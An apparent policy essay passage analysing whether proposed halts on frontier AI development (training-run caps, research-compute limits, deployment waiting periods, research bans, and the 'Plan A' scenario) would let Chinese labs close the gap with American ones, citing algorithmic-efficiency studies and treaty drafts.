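The best evidence against steady progress at fixed compute comes from an attempt to explain the 22,000-fold estimate. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) took a small, modern Transformer, undid its improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch to the Transformer from the LSTM, an older network design, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate reductions gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

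Including published estimates for mixture of experts, better training data and better ways of splitting text into tokens brings the total efficiency gain to about 76-fold over 11 years, or only 1.5-fold a year.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained both designs at several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extrapolate that at about 10²² operations, the scale of notable models in 2023, even an early Transformer would be 352 times as efficient as an LSTM.

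A second large gain came from correcting a mistake about how to allocate compute. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to increase network size faster than the amount of training text. DeepMind researchers found in 2022 that the two should grow in equal proportion. The old advice did little harm in small runs, but by 2023 correcting it improved efficiency by a factor of 3.7.

With these two changes, Gundlach and colleagues can explain a total gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that gain depends on size. They conclude that limits on compute could slow the discovery of new methods as well as their use, because researchers may not recognise an important idea if it does little in a small experiment.

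The experiments used networks of at most 29 million parameters, and the 352-fold figure extrapolates a trend far beyond that size. They also included no methods newer than 2023 and no reinforcement learning. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had found little sign that gains change with scale, but it relied on published models, where better methods and larger runs usually arrived together. The experiments separate the effects of method and scale more cleanly, so I would trust the direction of their results more than the exact numbers.

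How much this matters for a halt depends on how companies measure progress. Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The old methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match the new model, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. But part of that gain may come from the larger run. To check, the company trains a model with the new methods and only 10²⁵ operations. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match it, the gain at fixed compute is 2.5-fold.

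Davidson thinks the real correction is similarly modest because companies probably compare models only a few months apart, and compute grows little in that time. This is a good reason not to assume that progress would drop to 1.5-fold a year as soon as a halt began. The argument is weaker for a halt of several years, during which researchers might use up the ideas that work at the permitted size.

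Dependence on scale would also affect a leader and a follower differently. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. Better methods help only until A reaches T. Suppose both sides know methods worth 10, but the leader trains with 10 units of compute and the follower with 1. The leader's capability is 100 and the follower's is 1. If a cap holds compute at 10 units, better methods do nothing for the leader, while the follower can reach 100 by adding chips and using methods it already knows. The reality is surely less extreme, but a follower below the cap can still collect gains that the leader has already had.

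The same paper offers a more hopeful explanation for the pattern. Researchers may have found so many methods that suit large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If a halt fixed the size of runs, they would look for methods that work well at that size, and might find more than the historical record suggests.

### Cheaper models for followers, better models for leaders

A more efficient method helps every developer who knows about it, but what each gains depends on how much compute it has. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes an access effect, where more developers can afford a given level of performance, from a performance effect, where every developer can get a better model for the same money.

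They illustrate this with a hypothetical "Capability X". As methods improve, the developer with the most compute reaches X first. Later improvements let a developer with a moderate budget reach X too, but by then the larger developer has more advanced capabilities. Efficiency gains therefore spread older capabilities to more developers but don't necessarily close the gap between them and the leader.

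A cap on capability removes the performance effect for a leader at the limit but leaves the access effect in place. The leader can make its existing model more cheaply but can't build a better one, while the follower keeps improving until its model is as capable as the leader's. Under a cap on training operations, however, the leader can still use better methods to improve its models.

Suppose the follower trains with a tenth of the leader's compute, both know the same methods, and those methods become six times as efficient each year. Suppose also that each side's training compute normally grows 2.5-fold a year and that efficiency gains do not depend on scale.

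| Arrangement | When the follower draws level | What the leader gains by then |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | never | capability keeps rising |
| Cap on capability at the leader's level | after 10 months | no increase in capability |
| Cap on operations at the leader's level | after 30 months | as much as from 90 times the compute |

Better methods and more chips both help the follower catch up under the cap on capability. Under the cap on operations, better methods help both sides equally, so the follower closes the gap only by adding chips. The table's sixfold rate is too high if large runs are important for finding new methods. A slower rate would lengthen the catch-up time under the cap on capability but leave it at 30 months under the cap on operations.

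The access effect also reaches developers far behind the leading Chinese labs. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take less than 3 × 10²⁴ in two years. DeepSeek used slightly more than that to pretrain V3, which took under two months on 2,048 chips. backslashN concluded that computing clusters too small for an agreement to monitor might soon be enough to train dangerous models.

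### Experiments need chips too

Discovering better methods takes a lot of compute, even if each training run stays small. AI companies usually use more compute for experiments than for final training runs, as MiniMax and Zhipu do. In the same essay, Kaplan called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because labs need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

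Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt to describe how people, AI workers and chips combine:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour includes both human and AI work. The exponent on compute is close to the 0.51 implied by Parrack's figures. The table applies the formula to several invented cases.

| Change in labour | Change in research compute | Speed of progress |
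|---|---|---|
| none | 1.5 times as much | 1.2 times |
| none | half as much | 0.73 times |
| none | a tenth as much | 0.35 times |
| 4 times as much | none | 2.1 times |
| 4 times as much | a tenth as much | 0.76 times |

If a halt banned large runs but let companies use the idle chips for experiments, their methods might improve faster than before, at least until they needed a large run to test them. A lab that had spent a third of its compute on large runs would have 1.5 times as much for research. A limit on research compute would slow improvement. If a lab lost nine-tenths of its chips, even four times the labour wouldn't make up for the loss.

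### AI models as researchers

A halt would leave existing models running, and they can already do much of the work that these experiments require. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a recurring test in which a model receives code that trains a small AI model and tries to make it run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about threefold in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. This is a good test of the kind of engineering that would continue during a halt, but it has a clear goal and results that can be checked quickly.

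Anthropic also had Claude agents work on the open problem of how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and recovered roughly 23 percent of the performance lost by using a weak supervisor. The agents recovered 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, which would matter a lot if nobody could test ideas in large runs.

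Models are also getting better at choosing the next step in research. Anthropic took 129 research sessions in which a human had gone down an unhelpful path and asked various Claude models what to try next. Its best model's choice was better than the human's 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. The comparison favours the models because Anthropic picked moments when the human had done badly.

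Outside researchers have had trouble measuring how much AI speeds up AI research. Before METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was published, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Tadepalli, METR estimates that AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration in Anthropic's research over the past year. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, because a company with more productive researchers has a reason to buy them more chips, and those chips also speed up research. If Tadepalli is right, AI workers would speed up discovery less during a halt that kept research compute from growing.

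A freeze on capability would end the feedback loop in which better methods produce better AI models, which then find better methods. Existing models could still do useful research for years, but each new improvement would probably be harder to find. Under a cap on training operations, the loop could continue, because labs could stay within the limit while using new methods to train models that are better at research.

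If a mutual halt allowed research, American labs would probably come up with the most new ideas, because they have more chips and can use their strongest models before anyone else. In November, an internal Anthropic model scored 186.3 on the company's version of the capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best public model. By Parrack's estimate or Greenblatt's formula, extra research compute alone would make American labs nearly twice as fast as Chinese labs, and running more AI workers could make them faster still.

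Under a cap on capability, though, the American lab could use those ideas only to make its models cheaper, while a Chinese lab could use its own slower discoveries to approach the cap. If the United States also stopped research and China did not, only Chinese labs would still be working on better methods. They could use their own models to help with that work, which are months rather than years behind American models, and perhaps American models as well.

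If American labs could continue their research during a year-long halt, they would end it with a stock of unused methods. If efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, those methods would be worth as much as six times the compute in the labs' first new run. Some would probably fail at full size, though, as hyper-connections at first did for DeepSeek.

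## What a halt would have to cover to stop catch-up

Labs can keep finding better methods in small experiments, so a halt that stopped only large training runs would leave Chinese labs several ways to catch up. Other designs would restrict more than large runs. The table shows who I think would gain from each route under each design if both countries obeyed it.

| Design | Papers | Open-weight models | Distillation | Own efficiency research |
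|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the size of training runs | both | both, for modest changes | China | both, the US probably more |
| Limit on research compute | both | both | China | the US, which has more chips |
| Waiting period for new models | both | both | China, unless the wait covers customers too | both, but more slowly |
| Ban on research | both, from old papers only | both, for modest changes | China, in small runs | only a side that cheats |

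Only distillation clearly favours China in every row, because the stronger models are American. If the United States alone adopted a design, Chinese labs could use all four routes without restriction.

### A limit on the size of training runs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that fears superintelligence would wipe out humanity, has drafted a full treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. The draft sorts training runs by size:

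- Below 10²² operations, a lab needs no approval.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing, at the site.
- Above 10²⁴, training is illegal.
- For models that already exist, further training above 10²³ is illegal.

The main limit is far below the frontier, and even DeepSeek V3, pretrained in 2024 with 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, exceeded it. Neither country could train a new frontier model, but both could keep running their existing ones. At first this would work like a freeze. If research continued, though, labs could eventually match today's best models within the limit, and the old American lead would then matter little. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would fit under the limit in about four years. At the sixfold rate in some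 newer estimates, it would take about two and a half years.

To enforce the limit, the draft requires monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s running at their theoretical top speed would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

The draft lets people keep using open-weight models, because nobody can recall the copies. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations. The lower limit on further training is meant to stop developers from greatly improving them. That limit would have ruled out the training that turned Moonshot's K2 into K2.5, which used about thirty times as many operations as the draft allows.

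Distillation needs much less. Suppose a lab trained DeepSeek's V4-Pro on 100 billion fragments of text from a stronger model, about as much as MiniMax may have obtained from Claude. By the usual rule of thumb, this would take

6 × 49 billion × 100 billion ≈ 3 × 10²² operations

That is less than a third of the limit, but inspectors from both countries would still have to approve the run. With 4 billion fragments, which has been enough to distill a reasoning model, the same run would take about 10²¹ operations and need no approval. So a treaty that limited only the size of training runs would need a separate rule to stop China from distilling American models.

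### A limit on research compute

The AI Futures Project has mostly favoured limiting how much compute companies spend on making models more capable. Its *How to pace the US frontier*, published a week after the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, set out options for the United States to adopt alone and later extend to other countries.

The simplest option is a temporary pause in which companies must use all their compute to serve existing models to outside customers. It would be easy to enforce, but companies might generate training data in advance, and their engineers could still find cheaper ways to run models.

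In the next option, companies would devote at least 70 percent of their compute to outside customers and 25 percent to safety research, leaving 5 percent for making models more capable. The forecasters assume that the safety research would also advance capabilities about as much as spending another 5 percent of compute on them would. They are describing a time when AI can fully automate software engineering.

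This could end the United States' lead if China did nothing similar. On Parrack's estimate, a leading American lab has 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one, so 10 percent of the American lab's compute equals 35 percent of the Chinese lab's total. If the Chinese lab used 64 percent of its compute for capabilities research, as in Larsen and Dean's example of an unrestricted company, the American lab would progress at about three-quarters of the Chinese lab's speed. A lead equal to seven months of Chinese progress would then last a little over two years.

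The AI Futures Project expects domestic pacing to slow China as well, because Chinese labs would have weaker American models to distill and worse algorithms to steal. mtslive makes a similar argument. Nobody knows how large either effect would be.

Two details of the plan could help Chinese companies. First, companies would have to publish the code and results of their safety research, with some exceptions such as code that reveals a model's architecture. The forecasters want this because a company has little reason to pass off capabilities research as safety research if its competitors get the results too, but those competitors include Moonshot and DeepSeek. Second, companies would have to devote 70 percent of their compute to customers, which gives them less reason to turn suspicious ones away. The plan would not stop a Chinese customer from training on the answers it buys, although it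 would stop American companies from training on their customers' data.

A research limit also requires auditors to know what each chip is doing, so companies would have to log every job. Larsen and Dean think their basic method is too weak for a real slowdown, when companies would have strong reasons to cheat, but they think extra measures could keep the error to about 6 percent. If this means 6 percent of all a company's compute, a company allowed to use 15 percent for research could be using 21 percent. By the square-root rule, its research would be about 1.2 times as fast as the limit intended. That might be tolerable between American companies, but it would be harder to accept from a Chinese lab whose auditors Washington did not trust.

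### A waiting period for new models

Amodei's proposal restricts what companies do with a model after training it. For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and a government agency could make the wait much longer. Amodei wants to prevent models from building their successors without human involvement or understanding. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day wait.

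Lifland estimated how much these waits would delay two milestones:

| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very wide ranges. The figures for the longer wait also generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every model improvement. Amodei would apply it only to significant improvements.

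If the United States alone adopted the longer wait and Chinese labs kept up their pace, a two-month delay would cut a lead of four to nine months by between a quarter and half. A five-month delay could eliminate a lead at the short end of that range. These figures probably overstate the loss, because Chinese labs would also have to wait longer for better American models to distill.

The AI Futures Project has suggested a much longer wait, in which companies could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. A Chinese lab seven months behind the frontier would then be doing research with slightly better AI than an American lab, because it could use its newest model immediately.

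A waiting period also does not by itself prevent distillation. The AI Futures Project expects companies to release models to the public before using them in their own research, and welcomes this because society would see new abilities earlier. But a Chinese lab could collect a new model's answers from the day of its release, or use the model for AI research, while the American developer was still waiting to use it in its own research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) distinguishes a wait inside the company from a "uniform" one that also covers outside users. A uniform wait would deal with this problem, but the company would earn nothing from its new model in the meantime.

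Overall, they rate research limits as about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. Ideally they would combine the two, since a limit slows research immediately and a waiting period does more later. Both would probably need the same audits. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company could evade almost any such rule by doing forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

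### A ban that reaches research

None of these designs stops a follower from improving its methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated how much compute it took to develop each of 36 innovations used in pretraining Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among the innovations that needed a lot of compute, the requirement doubled every year. But Barnett did not expect limits on compute alone to slow innovation much.

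Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research directly. They worry that steady progress would eventually let ordinary computers train dangerous models, and they also worry about sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of normal progress. Inspectors might get no warning of the next such idea.

The draft restricts work that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, or that would help spread training across unmonitored sites. It also restricts work on designing better AI chips and improving how factories make them. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. An international body would decide which restricted work to prohibit and which to allow under supervision. Governments could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research,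 so China could learn about it only from papers that are already public.

Labs could use only methods from an approved list for runs above 10²² operations, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research. Inspectors would also work inside high-risk organisations, interview researchers and track their job changes. Members would offer whistleblowers asylum. Scher and colleagues point to the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which kept former Soviet nuclear scientists employed in peaceful work so that they would not help other countries build bombs.

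Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Intelligence agencies could plausibly track that many people. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with common hardware might escape notice. A project the size of DeepSeek's first GRPO experiment would be easy to hide among permitted work.

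AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic about inspections, and compares hiding an unapproved training run to taking off unnoticed by air-traffic control. The comparison is reasonable for a run that needs thousands of chips, but not for a research idea. A country that broke the research ban might be unable to use its discoveries during the halt without getting caught, but it could save them and train a much better model as soon as the halt ended.

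As written, the draft also could let the United States and China each block inspections on its own territory. Either country may request an inspection of a suspicious site, but the coalition's Executive Council must approve it unanimously, and those two countries would be the Council's first members.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project prefers a less strict international agreement. Its *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which a deal called Plan A delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls joint regulation with China the plan's "linchpin". In the scenario, American analysts keep insisting that China would gain a dangerous advantage if the United States slowed down alone, so the president proposes a joint regime and China accepts.

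According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the two governments would track 98.5 percent of AI chips and keep them in audited data centres. AI would advance quickly in the early 2030s, then pause mid-decade at the level of a human genius while researchers worked on alignment. Afterwards, they would deploy millions of these AIs. Developing ways to check compliance without relying on trust would take one or two years.

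The remaining 1.5 percent of chips matters more for China than for the United States. If the United States has nine times as much compute as China, as Parrack estimates, 1.5 percent of the total equals 15 percent of China's compute. If China used that much for a secret project, the United States would have 60 times as much compute to respond with. If both countries had dismantled most of their chips instead, the same project could be decisive.

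Plan A would probably let China catch up, because it caps AI at a fixed level of ability and labs below the cap could keep advancing. A Chinese lab that reached the cap a year after the Americans would still get there years before the pause ended. The plan is designed to make it safe for both countries to wait, and preserving the gap between them is at most a secondary aim.

### Measures against each route

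Washington could also try to block particular routes, with or without a halt. Most of these measures would not need China's consent.

**Blocking distillation.** American companies can check customers' identities, ban suspicious accounts and hide their models' reasoning. The checks inconvenience honest customers, and hiding the reasoning makes a model's answers harder to verify. More importantly, a lab that is behind needs only a small share of the answers it now collects. If Anthropic had blocked 99 percent of the 151 million exchanges it attributed to one Alibaba operation, 1.5 million would still have got through. If those were as long as MiniMax's exchanges are estimated to be on average, they would contain about 12 billion fragments of text, three times what developers have used to distill a reasoning model. Copying a broad range of skills would take more data, so partial blocking should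 still help, though it cannot remove answers that Chinese labs have already saved.

If a developer keeps a model for internal use only, Chinese labs can't query it. But the developer gives up revenue, and the public and most of the government take longer to learn what AI can do. Withholding a model also gives spies more reason to steal it.

A halt would have to include better laboratory security, because stolen weights would let China skip the training altogether. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) called American frontier research vulnerable to espionage and sabotage, "particularly from the CCP", and covered weaknesses ranging from hardware suppliers to staff. Better security takes money and time, as Anthropic's six-week delay showed, and it cannot stop departing employees from taking their knowledge with them. But unlike secrecy about research, it does little harm to safety, since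 it also keeps models away from criminals.

The agreement Scher and colleagues propose would make security harder. For any run above 10²² operations, a company would have to show all its training code and data to the coalition's inspectors. The inspectors would be supervised and could not take storage devices away, but they could still remember useful ideas. The coalition would also share information about these runs with both governments. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information.

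An American ban on new open-weight releases would achieve little, because the best open models are Chinese. It would mainly hurt American companies and academics who want a domestic model to build on. A mutual ban would do more, since Chinese labs could no longer build on each other's newest models. But it would also prevent American institutes such as CAISI from downloading new Chinese models to test, so Washington would know less about the size of the gap.

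**Limiting publication.** Keeping methods secret would slow followers, but it would also slow outside safety researchers. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* notes that OpenAI published GPT-3's architecture, training recipe and data in 2020, and Google published detailed scaling laws in 2022. It recommends that companies resume such disclosures to help outside work on alignment and security. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* goes further, calling for research open enough that people can see which developments are frightening and stop them.

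Governments could try to restrict only papers about capabilities, but the AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety with capabilities. Secrecy could hurt the United States too. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that the next breakthroughs in testing and safety may well come from China, and that both countries would benefit from sharing them.

No such measure affects a Chinese lab's own efficiency research. Washington can slow that research only by restricting the lab's access to chips or by persuading Beijing to restrict it.

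### Why China might refuse

The more thoroughly a deal stopped China from catching up, the less reason China would have to sign it. Beijing would have to stop its labs' research, admit inspectors and accept second place, perhaps for decades. Qi reported that Chinese experts already suspect American calls for a slowdown are meant to contain China. A cap would be easier for Beijing to accept but would let China catch up.

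By mid-September 2026, both leaders had rejected an AI slowdown, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). Trump wrote that the only guardrail the United States needed was a strong and smart president. The two governments have since agreed to talk about superintelligence, but not to limit it.

Whether Beijing would accept second place depends on what it expects without a deal. A freeze at today's gap might be the best position it can get if it thinks a chip shortage will leave Chinese labs further and further behind, but it would lose the chance to catch up if it thinks they will soon draw level. Salib and Goldstein's proposed threat to throttle Chinese AI would work by making China more likely to fall further behind. But an American government that expected to pull further ahead would have less reason to agree to a freeze. A deal that preserves the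 gap therefore requires either that the two governments have different forecasts or that some danger worries both of them more than losing the race.

Scher and colleagues rely on shared danger to persuade both governments. They think even a 10 percent chance of human extinction should be enough, although they admit that the political will does not yet exist. Their plan also offers China the same veto as the United States over the coalition's decisions, and Chinese inspectors could refuse to approve American training runs. Members could normally sell AI chips to each other, which would in effect end American controls on chip exports to China. They list the loss of the American technological lead among the plan's drawbacks.

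In return, China would give up its ambitions in chipmaking. Washington could veto sales of chipmaking machines, and the research ban would cover better chips and better ways to make them. Huawei and its suppliers could not legally close the technical gap with Nvidia and TSMC, so China would have more chips but would depend on foreigners for the best ones. Beijing has spent years trying to escape that dependence. American opponents would object just as strongly to the chip sales, which would shrink the advantage that Parrack considers more important than the lead in models.

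Better verification would help with part of the problem. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident that the other is restrained too. In November, the Chinese and Western researchers Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argued in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification could let the two countries cooperate on more kinds of risk. Inspections can assure Beijing that Americans are obeying the terms, but they would not make unequal terms more attractive.

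Wagman suggests that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs that would trigger enforceable brakes. Chinese labs could keep advancing until a warning sign appeared, so China would not have to accept second place when it signed. The United States would have to accept that those labs might have caught up by then.
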